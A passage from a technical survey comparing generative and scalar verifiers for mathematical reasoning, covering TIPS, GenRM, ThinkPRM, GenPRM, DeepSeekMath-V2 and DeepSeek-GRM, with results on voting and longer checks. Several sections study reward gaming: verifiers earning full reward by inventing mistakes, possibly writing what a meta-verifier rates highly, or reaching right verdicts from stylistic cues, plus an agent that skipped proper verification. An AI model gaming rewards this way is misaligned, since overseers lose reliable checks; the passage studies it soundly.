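The left side is the information that the written reasoning adds about the steps. H measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Suppose that reading alone leaves the model with even odds on the answer, or 1 bit of uncertainty. If 10% of its final predictions are wrong, that subtracts 0.47 bits. If someone who knew every step label could still misjudge the answer 5% of the time, that subtracts another 0.29. The reasoning must then add at least 0.24 bits of information about the steps. If 20% of the predictions are wrong, the bound falls just below zero, so it no longer shows that the reasoning adds any information.

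A verifier could satisfy the bound without checking a single step. It could solve the problem from scratch and compare its answer with the solution's. This would be enough because the fact that an answer is wrong gives some information about the steps. The theorem also doesn't show that the model's step labels will be right. The case for TIPS therefore depends on ProcessBench, where a verifier has to identify which step went wrong.

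Fan's team trained on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, each labelled only by its final answer. Average F1 rose from 63.8 to 77.7 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 60.3 to 85.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version of the same model trained to reason at length. With a single verdict, Qwen3-4B-Thinking then beats GenPRM-32B with eight votes and Qwen's largest scalar PRM, but not o1-mini.

Part of the thinking model's gain may come from learning to finish its checks in the required format, as with ThinkPRM. Before training, the thinking model scored 52.1 on GSM8K, the easiest set, and 70.1 on the harder MATH problems. If mathematical ability were its only limit, it would probably have scored higher on GSM8K than on MATH.

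Two controls help to explain the improvement. In the first, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave only its labels, without written reasoning. Training then raised F1 by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when the model reasoned first, and made its predictions about final answers worse. StepWiser's verdict-only models did improve, but they received rewards for each step label. When only the outcome is rewarded, written reasoning is apparently necessary to connect the reward to the steps. The second control trained the same model to solve mathematics problems instead of checking them. It improved on one of two competition tests but scored 62.8 on ProcessBench, slightly less than before, so general practice in mathematics doesn't explain the gain from TIPS.

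The method does not work with every base model. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its predictions about final answers improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version of the model that had already been trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved on both measures. This may explain the conflict with *RL Tango*, whose verifier also started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without special training in long reasoning. Step labels may matter most for base models that don't already check solutions step by step. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter.

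Gains were smaller on tasks where an AI agent searches for information or uses tools. Accuracy in finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, to between 45.0% and 49.1%. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, even if no step it took was clearly wrong. The outcome is then still very uncertain when the step labels are known, and the bound guarantees less.

Better error-finding also barely improved best-of-8 selection. The solutions the thinking model picked were correct 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after, while a perfect selector would reach 78.1%.

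### Checking the verifier's criticisms

A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so a proof verifier has to learn from expert grades. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one to list the faults in a proof and then give it a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. If the expert's score is s, the reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier can earn this reward in full without finding the real error in a proof. For example, if an expert gives a score of 0 to a proof with a gap in its seventh step, a verifier that misses the gap but invents a mistake in the second step still earns the full reward if it also gives a 0. Invented mistakes matter because the generator revises its proof to address the verifier's criticisms.

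The researchers therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check the criticisms. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict these grades, and its own grade became a factor in the verifier's reward:

R = R_format · R_score · R_meta

Because the factors multiply, a correct score with worthless criticisms now receives no reward. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Score accuracy alone therefore does not measure how good a verifier's analyses are. However, the same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than better analyses.

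Because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, the team could also label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses a proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether each reported fault is real. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no fault is confirmed, it gets 1. This process replaced human graders in the last two rounds of training. The resulting generator scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human scored 90, but that result reflects the whole system and a large amount of test-time compute.

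*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) instead uses one model to propose as many errors as it can and a validator, trained by reinforcement learning, to reject those that are invented or too minor to matter.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Experiments with proof verifiers provide some evidence that rewarding correct verdicts can teach a model something other than mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 3,000 human-graded proofs, rewarding it for each correct verdict. Its F1 on a separate set of competition proofs rose from 37.2 to 68.8, but the model had scored 69.3 before this training when given a stricter prompt.

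The team also tested the verifier on hard problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem so that the verifier couldn't use the topic to predict correctness. Among the solutions it accepted, 60.4% had the right answer before training and 62.6% after it, which is within the noise. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the verifier had mostly learned to be stricter and to notice stylistic signs such as missing justifications. Even a rule that looked only for the word "triangle" and a line of three dashes was right 65% of the time on one set of graded proofs, more often than GPT-4.1.

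In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on reasons more directly, in models that choose the better of two responses. They compared each model's reasons with a list from human experts. The untrained model's reasons covered 25% of those on the list. Rewarding only correct choices lowered this to 21%, while multiplying that reward by a score for the reasons raised it to 37%. When only correct choices were rewarded, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other grew from 18% to 62%. Checking evidence takes effort and earned the model little extra reward. The effect on PRMs could be smaller, because steps in mathematics may leave less room for vague reasons than chat responses do.

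Strong general models also often reject invalid proofs for unsound reasons. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs with expert analyses, and counted a verdict only if its explanation agreed with the expert's. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with a sound explanation. About a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons.

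StepWiser's scores measure only its verdicts, not how often its reasoning is sound, though finding the first wrong step by luck is harder than judging a whole solution correctly by luck. For TIPS, two annotators with doctoral-level training read the trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct model's checks of 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model located the first error in 47 and explained it correctly in 38 of those. Without the same count for the untrained model, we can't tell whether rewarding only the outcome made the explanations better or worse.

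## Scalar and generative verifiers trained from the same base model

Three of the groups that built generative verifiers also trained a verifier from the same base model that outputs its verdict immediately. Their comparisons still differ in what else they change.

| Generative verifier | Rival from the same base | What only the generative verifier has |
|---|---|---|
| GenRM, "Yes" or "No" only | Scalar | A word as its output, and practice in writing solutions |
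| GenRM, full version | Scalar | All of that, plus written reasoning, checks to imitate and 32 votes |
| ThinkPRM | One label token per step | Written reasoning and checks to imitate |
| GenPRM | "Yes" or "No" only | Written reasoning, code and checks to imitate |

Only the GenRM comparisons change the form of the output. Khalifa and colleagues call the baseline for ThinkPRM discriminative, but it learns to predict "+" or "−" after each step, much like a direct generative PRM. Zhao and colleagues did not train a value head on GenPRM's data either. The ThinkPRM and GenPRM experiments can therefore show what reasoning adds, but not the effect of output form.

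### Perfect checks for string puzzles

GenRM, the 2024 verifier of Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, judges whole solutions, so the scalar verifier it is compared with is an ORM. Two of the test tasks are joining the last letters of a list of words, so that "Noah Paul Elisha Rebecca" becomes "hlaa", and sorting a list of words alphabetically. Both verifiers started from Gemma-2B, which also wrote the answers, and were trained on lists of two to four words. They were tested on longer lists, with six words for the letter task and five for sorting.

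The generator alone solved 5% of these puzzles on average. Using GenRM to choose among 32 answers raised this to 45.3%, close to what a perfect selector would achieve and well above the scalar verifier's result.

This is an unusually favourable test for a generative verifier, because a computer program wrote the checks that GenRM learned from. For the list "Jacob, Vivian", the program's check tests whether the answer has as many letters as there are words, and then whether "b" is the last letter of "J a c o b". Spelling the word out probably helps a great deal, since a language model normally receives a name as one or two tokens rather than as letters. These checks in effect gave GenRM a correct procedure for lists of any length. The scalar verifier had to learn one from about 50,000 answers labelled right or wrong (100,000 for sorting), and a rule that fits short lists may not work for longer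 ones. The result shows how much written checks can help when they contain no errors, but checks of mathematics are rarely free of errors.

### Grade-school training, competition tests

For mathematics, the team trained verifiers with up to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K and used them to choose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro. In the best-known result, accuracy on the GSM8K test problems rose from 73% to 93.4%. But 73% is the generator's accuracy without a verifier, so the 20-point gain includes whatever a scalar verifier would also have achieved. The "16–40% improvement" on the GenRM project page appears to use the same baseline, since the gains over the generator alone are 40.3 points on the puzzles, 20.4 on GSM8K and 16.6 on MATH.

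The published paper plots the scalar verifier's scores but doesn't give the numbers. The axis of its GSM8K chart starts at about 84%, so the scalar verifier must account for at least half of the gain. Another chart labels GenRM's advantage on GSM8K as 1.2×, which would mean that GenRM needs about 13 solutions to match a competing method that uses 16, though the method isn't named in the label. Either way, GenRM's lead over a scalar verifier on familiar problems is much smaller than 20 points.

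GenRM's lead over the scalar verifier is larger on harder problems. Verifiers trained only on GSM8K were used to choose among 32 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The generator alone solved 28% of the problems, compared with 44.6% when GenRM chose the solutions. GenRM matched the scalar verifier's 32-solution result with only 5 solutions per problem. It was ahead at all three model sizes and all five MATH difficulty levels, with especially good results in algebra and precalculus.

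The ratio of 32 to 5 overstates the difference in accuracy. Best-of-N accuracy rises steeply over the first few solutions and then flattens, so a verifier that is a few points better can match the other's final accuracy with far fewer solutions. Still, because the comparison used the same solutions, training problems and base model, it is good evidence that the generative verifier transferred better from easy problems to hard ones.

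The team tuned the scalar verifier carefully, trying six learning rates and several settings for weight decay and dropout, and chose the best on held-out problems. The best learning rate was the lowest of the six, so an even lower one might have worked better.

### How much the word "Yes" is worth

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues also trained a version of GenRM that answers "Yes" or "No" without writing anything first. In their first paper, from August 2024, they reported that it matched or beat the scalar verifier on all three tasks, and took this as a sign that predicting words makes better use of what the model learned in pretraining. The published version more cautiously describes the results as comparable or slightly better.

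Even a slight lead for the "Yes" or "No" model may not come from its output form. Unlike the scalar model, it was also trained to write correct solutions, which helps verification. On GSM8K it kept a lead without this training, so the output form may help, but only slightly. This is consistent with the formulas for the two models, which are nearly the same.

Most of the full version's advantage must therefore come from the written reasoning and the averaging of 32 verdicts that it adds to a one-word answer. The main charts don't separate the effects of these two additions.

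The team's examples suggest what the reasoning does. The scalar verifier gave 0.999 to the solution that overlooked the word "each" and 0.841 to the one that divided 90 minutes by 7.5 hours. GenRM rejected both after writing out the calculations. In another example, it reached the right verdict less directly. The problem, in paraphrase, is to find Jim's age now, given that John is 28 and was twice as old as Jim when a series came out 20 years ago. John was 8 then and Jim was 4, so Jim is now 24. The solution confuses the two dates and answers 44. GenRM approved the step that contains the confusion, then decided that the final answer was wrong, solved the problem itself and got 24. It gave the solution a score of 0.

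The team traces this behaviour to the training checks, which Gemini wrote with access to a correct solution. Gemini set out an "Expected Answer" beside the steps of the solution it was checking, so GenRM learned to produce its own expected answers. This works well for judging a whole solution, but it would be a failure for a PRM, because the check marked the step containing the mistake as correct.

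### ThinkPRM against a twin with 88 times the labels

Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM-14B on 1,000 written verifications containing about 8,000 step labels. They trained its scalar counterpart, DiscPRM-14B, from the same R1-Distill-Qwen model on all of PRM800K, which has 712,000 labels on 98,000 solutions. ThinkPRM still outperformed DiscPRM by up to 8 points when both judged whole solutions from the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. They also trained counterparts on 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 solutions, and ThinkPRM's results improved much more per additional label.

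The difference in labels is less surprising given that the base model could already check solutions. ThinkPRM's 8,000 labels mainly served to select examples of well-organised checking. The scalar twin had to learn to reach a verdict without writing anything, although its base model had been trained to reason at length before answering. Using the same base model therefore doesn't make the comparison neutral, because a model trained this way suits the generative design better. A scalar PRM might do better from a base without that training, such as the Qwen2.5-Math models.

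The way the team combined the twin's step scores may also have put it at a disadvantage. They scored each solution by its last step, although the product or minimum of the step scores tends to work better for PRMs trained on human labels. ThinkPRM, by contrast, generates its verdict on the whole solution based on its checks of all the steps. The choice of scoring rule often makes little difference, so this may not explain much of the gap, but it would be easy to test.

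The team used only 100 problems from MATH-500 to save computation, and the results depended on how the system used the verifier. When the 14-billion-parameter verifiers helped to choose among finished solutions, ThinkPRM's accuracy was higher than the scalar verifier's or about the same, depending on the number of solutions. In guided beam search, with 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers and a small Llama model as the generator, ThinkPRM was ahead by about 5 points, or about five problems. ThinkPRM also did better on AIME 2024, but that competition has only 30 problems, so each one counts for more than 3 points.

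The team expected reasoning to help most on hard problems. Consistent with this, ThinkPRM's advantage on MATH-500 was mainly at the upper three of the five difficulty levels. However, with 100 problems in total, each level had only about 20.

### Physics and code

Both verifiers were trained only on mathematics, so Khalifa and colleagues also tested them on physics and programming. The physics test used 86 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, with solutions by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The programming test used 200 problems from LiveCodeBench, with solutions by a Qwen model specialised in code. ThinkPRM beat the scalar verifier by 8 points in physics and 4.5 in programming.

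These gaps are the main evidence from this paper that generative PRMs generalise better, and they rest on few cases. The 8-point gap in physics is about 7 questions, and the 4.5-point gap in code is 9 problems out of 200. In physics, ThinkPRM might, for example, have been right on 11 questions that its twin got wrong, and wrong on 4 that its twin got right. Two equally good verifiers would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight. The 8-point gap was also measured at 32 solutions per question, where the twin's accuracy dropped sharply, so it probably overstates the usual difference.

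| Test | Cases | ThinkPRM's lead | Lead in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, guided search | 100 | About 5 points | About 5 |
| GPQA physics, 32 solutions | 86 | 8 points | About 7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 200 | 4.5 points | 9 |

All three differences favour ThinkPRM, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern. But the amount of training could also explain the out-of-domain results. The twin trained on 98 times as many mathematics solutions, which should help it on mathematics but may also have made it more specialised. ThinkPRM itself got worse outside mathematics with more training, and the lightly trained version was the one that beat the twin in physics and code.

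A fairer test of generalisation would compare models with similar amounts of training, such as ThinkPRM with 65,000 checks and the twin with the full set, or both models with 1,000 solutions. The paper reports neither comparison for physics or code. It mentions that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a scalar PRM from a different base, also did poorly on the programming problems. That model was trained on a large amount of mathematics too, so comparing it with ThinkPRM has the same problem. Lee and colleagues' study of fourteen subject areas is a much broader test.

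### GenPRM without its reasoning

The comparison by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to changing only the reasoning. They trained a direct generative PRM on the same 23,000 examples as GenPRM-7B, but to answer "Yes" or "No" for each step without the written analysis or the code. Both models give their verdicts through the same word-predicting layer. The table compares the direct model with GenPRM giving a single verdict per step. "Errors found" is the percentage of flawed ProcessBench solutions in which the model located the first error, and "accepted" is the percentage of correct solutions that it passed.

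| Problem set | Errors found, direct | Errors found, GenPRM | Accepted, direct | Accepted, GenPRM | F1, direct | F1, GenPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52.7 | 67.7 | 81.4 | 94.0 | 63.9 | 78.7 |
| MATH | 55.9 | 74.6 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 65.8 | 80.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.8 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 76.6 | 54.5 | 72.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 45.5 | 63.5 | 72.6 | 77.4 | 55.9 | 69.8 |

Average F1 rises from 60.0 for the direct model to 75.2 for the model that uses reasoning and code. Both models output a word and neither uses voting, so the 15-point gain comes from the reasoning and code, or from training on them. The direct model kept the word-predicting layer, but that was not enough to make it a strong verifier.

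GenPRM finds more errors in every set and also accepts more correct solutions, so the reasoning doesn't simply make the model stricter or more lenient. The improvement averages about 19 points for errors and 8 for correct solutions. The larger gain on errors makes sense if many errors only become visible when a verifier redoes a calculation.

The gain in F1 is about as large on GSM8K (14.8 points) as on Omni-MATH (13.9), and somewhat larger on OlympiadBench (17.7). If written reasoning helped mainly because some steps need more sequential calculation than one pass allows, GSM8K should gain the least, because its grade-school problems have short steps. The similar gains fit better with the idea that the model had learned to check only in writing. They also do not support Khalifa's finding that reasoning helps mostly on hard problems, though the two tests measure different things.

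Zhao and colleagues' separate figures for reasoning and code all use eight votes. Comparing the reasoning-only model's 78.8 with the direct model's 60.0 would therefore count the effect of voting as part of the gain from reasoning. For the full GenPRM, going from one verdict to eight adds 5.3 points. If voting helped the reasoning-only model equally, it would score about 73.5 with a single verdict. Reasoning would then account for roughly 13 or 14 of the 15 points, and code for the rest.

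Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a scalar PRM whose base model comes from the same family as GenPRM-7B's, scores less than 2 points below GenPRM-7B after training on many more labelled solutions. In this family, written reasoning seems to have helped more by compensating for fewer labels than by raising the best score a single verdict can reach.

### What the teacher's text contributes

The models in each pair also differ in their training data. The generative PRMs were trained on text written by a stronger model, a version of QwQ, while their counterparts were trained only on labels. On MATH problems, GenPRM writes about 345 tokens per step. If the checks in its training data were about as long, it was trained on hundreds of tokens of explanation for every "Yes" or "No" given to the direct model. The generative model might do better because it reasons before each verdict, or because it had more informative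 training data.

In GenPRM's case, both models trained on the same filtered solutions, so the direct model also benefited from QwQ's help in removing bad labels. The training data differ only in the explanations, so the labels are not part of this problem.

GenRM shows that the quality of the explanations used for training can matter. A 7-billion-parameter GenRM verifier chose a right answer to 91.7% of GSM8K problems when Gemini was given a correct solution while writing the explanations, and 87.8% when it wasn't. Both verifiers wrote out their reasoning and averaged 32 verdicts, so the difference of nearly 4 points came from giving Gemini the solutions. A scalar verifier trained on right-or-wrong labels can't get that extra information.

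The much smaller Gemma models trained on Gemini's checks were better verifiers than Gemini was when prompted to check solutions and given 32 votes. Filtering the checks and showing Gemini correct solutions evidently made the training data better than Gemini's unaided judgement.

GenPRM's component tests are a further clue because they include versions that have the same training and differ only in what they write at test time. Each score uses eight votes.

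| Training | What the model writes at test time | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | 79.3 |
| Reasoning and code | Code only, with its output | 66.5 |
| Reasoning and code | Code only, without running it | 61.5 |
| Labels only | Nothing | 60.0 |

A model that trained on all of QwQ's text but writes only code, and never runs it, does hardly better than the direct model that never saw the text. This suggests that training on the text helps little unless the model also writes out its reasoning at test time. However, the model always wrote its analysis before the code in training, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar situation of writing code without it.

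In two experiments by other teams, a teacher's text was neither necessary for written reasoning to help nor enough to ensure that it did. StepWiser learned from its own checks, with no teacher's text, and written reasoning still helped its larger version a great deal. The ScalePRM verifier learned from a stronger model's checks but did slightly worse with written reasoning than with verdicts alone. One plausible reason ScalePRM's result differs from GenPRM's is that ScalePRM's base model had no special training in long reasoning, although StepWiser's had none either.

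### An experiment that would separate the two

To measure how much the teacher contributes, researchers would have to vary the training text and the text generated at test time independently. They would need four models trained from the same base model on the same solutions and labels, each limited to one verdict per step.

| | Gives its verdict at once | Writes reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| No text from a stronger model | A scalar PRM trained on the labels | A generative PRM trained on checks that the base model wrote itself |
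| Text from a stronger model | A scalar PRM that first learned to write the stronger model's checks | A generative PRM trained on the stronger model's checks |

GenPRM fills the bottom-right cell, and its direct counterpart fills the top left, though with a one-word answer instead of a value head. Of the two missing models, the bottom-left one would be more informative. It would learn to write QwQ's checks, then receive a value head and train on the labels, and at test time it would output only a number. If it scored close to GenPRM's 75, most of the gain would come from learning to write the checks, and a scalar PRM could have the benefit without writing them at test time. If it stayed near 60, the gain would depend on reasoning at test time. Adding a version of the same model that directly answers "Yes" or "No" would show whether the value head makes a difference.

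To train the model in the top right, the base model would write checks of the training solutions, and the researchers would keep those whose verdicts match the labels. A weak checker fails most often on difficult steps, so this filter would remove many of the hard examples. All four models would therefore have to train on the solutions that remain. Otherwise the self-taught model would train on easier examples than the others, and the comparison would again mix two differences. Running the experiment with two base models, one trained to reason at length and one not, would test whether the result depends on a base that already suits generative verification.

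## What verifiers gain from more computation

The comparisons so far changed the verifier's output, training text or base model. To measure how much extra compute helps, researchers keep one trained verifier and have it do more work on the same solutions. It can check each solution several times and combine the verdicts, or write one longer check. An ordinary scalar PRM can do neither, because it generates no text and gives the same score on every run.

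### How votes combine

Verdict voting works when the errors of different checks cancel out. If each verdict is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the chance that a majority of seven is right is

P = Σⱼ C(7, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)⁷⁻ʲ, with j running from 4 to 7

where C(7, j) is the number of ways to pick j verdicts out of seven. At p = 75% this comes to about 93%. At p = 45% it comes to about 39%.

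Verdicts from one model tend to share mistakes, though. Suppose that each verdict is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the steps, but only 30% of the time on the other, misleading quarter. A single verdict is still right 75% of the time, but voting now improves accuracy very little.

| Votes | Every step at 75% | Three-quarters of steps at 90%, one quarter at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
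| 3 | 84% | 78% |
| 7 | 93% | 78% |
| Very many | 100% | 75% |

With enough votes, the system always returns the verifier's most common verdict on a step, which is wrong for the misleading quarter of steps. The first few votes help because they correct errors on ordinary steps. Later votes mostly remove the cases in which the verifier got a misleading step right by luck.

Many systems average probabilities instead of counting verdicts. GenPRM accepts a step if the average probability of "Yes" reaches 0.5, so one check near 1 can outweigh several just below 0.5. For example, checks of 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.98 average 0.58, so the step passes even though a majority vote would reject it. The two methods hardly differ for a verifier like ThinkPRM, whose probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1.

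### Eight checks instead of one

Zhao and colleagues tested GenPRM on ProcessBench with one check per solution and with eight. Each check separately covers the whole solution, so if the verifier misreads step 2 in one check, the mistake can affect its analysis of step 5 in that check but not in the other seven. The last four columns give the change in F1 from one check to eight.

| GenPRM size | Average, one check | Average, eight checks | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
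|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 57.3 | 63.4 | −1.5 | +7.8 | +10.2 | +8.0 |
| 7 billion | 75.2 | 80.5 | +2.3 | +5.4 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| 32 billion | 77.6 | 82.6 | +2.0 | +4.6 | +6.1 | +7.3 |

With eight votes, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scores higher than both Qwen's 72-billion-parameter scalar PRM (78.3) and the larger GenPRM with one check. Voting adds about 5 points for each of the two bigger GenPRM models, so a better verifier seems to benefit nearly as much from it, at least in this range.

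The gains are larger on the harder sets, only partly because those sets leave more room for improvement. Voting removed 23% of the 7-billion-parameter model's shortfall from a perfect score on Omni-MATH, but only 11% on GSM8K. Most of the mistakes that remain on GSM8K's grade-school problems are probably ones the model makes nearly every time.

Voting improves both components of the F1 score. Averaged over the four sets, it raised the share of errors that the 7-billion-parameter model located by 5 percentage points and the share of correct solutions it accepted by 5.5 points. Written reasoning, by contrast, had mainly helped the model find errors.

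The figures for correct solutions also give a rough idea of how many errors the eight checks share. With one check, the model accepts 77.4% of the correct solutions on Omni-MATH. It rejects a solution if it rejects any step, so if each solution has eight steps, this figure implies false alarms on about 3% of steps. If those false alarms were independent from one check to the next, averaging eight checks would remove nearly all of them, and the model would accept almost every correct solution. It accepts 85.1%, which lowers the share wrongly rejected only from 22.6% to 14.9%, so most of its false alarms must recur from check to check.

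The smallest model's result on GSM8K resembles the misleading quarter in the example above. With eight votes, it accepted more correct solutions (97.4%, up from 92.7%) but located fewer errors (34.8%, down from 37.0%). If the model misses an error in most of its checks, a single check will still sometimes catch it, but a majority vote usually won't. The average of the two percentages rose by about a point, but F1 fell from 52.8 to 51.3 because it depends more on the lower one. The drop in located errors is small and could be due to chance. Still, more votes may not help a weak verifier catch more mistakes.

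### Longer checks

GenPRM writes somewhat more on harder problems without being instructed to. It averages 345 tokens per step on MATH, 433 on AIME 2024 and 503 on Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems. Khalifa and colleagues forced ThinkPRM to write more by adding the words "Let's verify again" when it finishes a check, so that it continues with the first check still in its context. They call this sequential scaling, and they call ordinary verdict voting parallel scaling.

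ThinkPRM improved as its checks grew longer, while an untrained judge built on the same base model got worse after about 16,000 tokens. ThinkPRM beat the judge by 7.2 points at the same token budget. The longest checks covered only 200 Omni-MATH problems because of the computation required. The judge was already prone to loops, so instructing it to verify again may only have prolonged them. Extra length seems to help only if the verifier can already finish a check.

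ThinkPRM also beat its label-trained counterpart by 15 F1 points in this test. The longer checks explain only part of that lead, since ThinkPRM was already up to 8 points ahead with checks of normal length.

Parallel scaling also helped. In guided beam search on 100 MATH problems, averaging four checks by the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Using four or eight checks also improved the 14-billion-parameter model's choices among finished solutions.

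Khalifa and colleagues then compared the two methods directly, testing two or four parallel checks against one check extended to the same number of tokens. The results were close, with parallel checks slightly ahead in some cases. A longer check can correct its earlier reasoning and carry out a longer chain of dependent calculations, while parallel checks are fresh attempts that can't build on one another. If ThinkPRM failed mainly because its checks were too short for the calculations required, longer checks should have done clearly better. They didn't, so its errors at this length are more likely to be slips or misreadings. Parallel checks are also more practical because they can run at the same time.

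### Voting on whole responses

DeepSeek-GRM, a 2025 reward model by Liu and colleagues, provides the most detailed data on what makes votes useful. It judges whole responses to requests of any kind rather than individual steps. Liu and colleagues suggest it could serve as a PRM but barely explore this, so its results are evidence about voting in general.

The model, built on Gemma-2-27B, first writes principles, or criteria suited to the request. It then critiques the responses against these principles and scores each response with a whole number from 1 to 10. In a preliminary test on difficult chat comparisons, plain Gemma-2-27B was right 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with filtered principles from GPT-4o. The last figure is inflated because the team kept the principles that had led to correct scores.

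DeepSeek-GRM is trained in two stages. In the first, a larger DeepSeek model judges each training example three times. The team discards judgements that favour the wrong response, and drops examples that the model judges correctly all three times because they are too easy. For some examples the prompt reveals the best response, but this sometimes leads the model to skip the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek-GRM learns to write the remaining judgements and trains on about a million general instructions. The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward is 1 if the judgement gives the highest score to the response labelled best, and −1 otherwise.

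At test time, DeepSeek-GRM samples several judgements, each with its own principles, and adds up the scores. It shuffles the responses before each judgement so that their order cannot consistently favour one of them. Some judgements are still poor, so the team trained a second model, the meta RM, to estimate whether a judgement is correct. The system then counts only the half of the judgements that the meta RM rates highest. The meta RM is a scalar model, so the best version of DeepSeek-GRM uses a scalar verifier to check a generative one.

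The table gives the average over four sets of scores from general reward-model benchmarks.

| Judgements sampled | All votes counted | Better half counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Going from 8 votes to 32 adds less than a point in either column. The gain over a single judgement is also smaller against a better baseline. The 67.9 is for a randomly sampled judgement, but a single judgement scored 69.9 when the model always chose the most probable next token. Compared with 69.9, 32 plain votes add 1.1 points rather than 3.1, and the filtered votes add 2.9. Part of the gain from voting therefore comes from cancelling the noise that sampling introduced. GenPRM's single checks were also random samples, so some of its 5-point gain may have the same source.

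Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, made voting more useful. After the first stage, a single sampled judgement scored 67.8 and a vote over eight scored 69.3. After the second, a single judgement scored 67.9 and a vote over eight scored 70.6, so a test with only one sample per response would have missed most of the benefit. The second stage seems to have changed which errors the samples share more than how often each sample is wrong.

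The meta RM filters out bad votes, and it can also replace voting. When the system sampled 32 judgements and kept only the one the meta RM rated highest, it scored 71.5, slightly more than when it added up all 32.

Liu and colleagues also compared extra votes with extra parameters on RewardBench. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 86.0 with one judgement, 88.5 with 32 votes and 90.4 with 32 filtered votes. A 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4 with one judgement. They conclude that more computation at test time can beat a larger model, but the larger model had much less training, with only 50,000 sampled judgements and no reinforcement learning, because they lacked the computing resources. A fully trained larger model might well have outscored the smaller one, even with its extra votes.

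On the tasks closest to a PRM's work, DeepSeek-GRM scored below a scalar model even with voting. These tasks form one of the four score sets and have responses that a program can check for correctness, including mathematics and code. A scalar reward model from the same base, trained on compatible data, scored 66.7 on this set. DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8 with one judgement, 60.4 with 32 votes and 63.2 with the filter. Its overall lead came from the other sets. Liu and colleagues suggest that a generative model needs stronger reasoning to examine such responses properly. A result from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, is consistent with this explanation. On a sample of 300 RewardBench comparisons, it scored 95.6 in the reasoning category, more than any version of DeepSeek-GRM, though it did poorly on safety.

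### Repeated scores for AI agents

In July 2026, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, applied the same idea to agents, models that carry out long tasks by taking actions such as running commands. They did not train a verifier. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare two attempts at a task and score each on a scale with 20 levels. Instead of taking the model's most likely score, the system reads the probability of every level and computes the average:

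score = Σ_g P(g) · g, with g running from 1 to 20

If the model assigns a probability of 60% to a score of 18 and 40% to a score of 15, the expected score is 16.8. The system can average these expected scores over several evaluations and several criteria.

Kwok and colleagues measured each change on pairs of attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line work. Each pair had one successful and one failed attempt, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher.

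| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Using 20 score levels instead of 1 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Averaging 16 evaluations instead of 1 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Averaging three criteria instead of using one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Using more score levels requires no extra reasoning, but it raised accuracy more than 16 evaluations did, partly because coarse scores often tie. An ordinary judge, which outputs one whole number, tied on 26.7% of pairs after one evaluation and on 5.5% after 16. The averaged score, which is calculated from the judge's probabilities, never tied, and with one evaluation it was already about as accurate as the ordinary judge with 16. Reading the probabilities therefore provided much of the benefit of repeated voting with almost no extra computation.

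One pair of attempts illustrates this. The task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other stopped waiting and ran the original on a modified copy of the database, so it never properly confirmed that its own query gave the same output. Gemini reliably noticed this flaw in its written reasoning, but described the difference between the attempts in mild terms. On a five-point scale, it gave them equal scores in 88 of 100 runs. With probabilities and 20 levels, it scored the sound attempt higher in 77 runs and lower in 23. The errors vary from run to run, so a majority vote over several runs would nearly always get this pair right.

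For other pairs, repetition stops helping. If b is the verifier's consistent error on an attempt and s² is the variance of its scores from run to run, then averaging K runs leaves an expected squared error of

b² + s²/K

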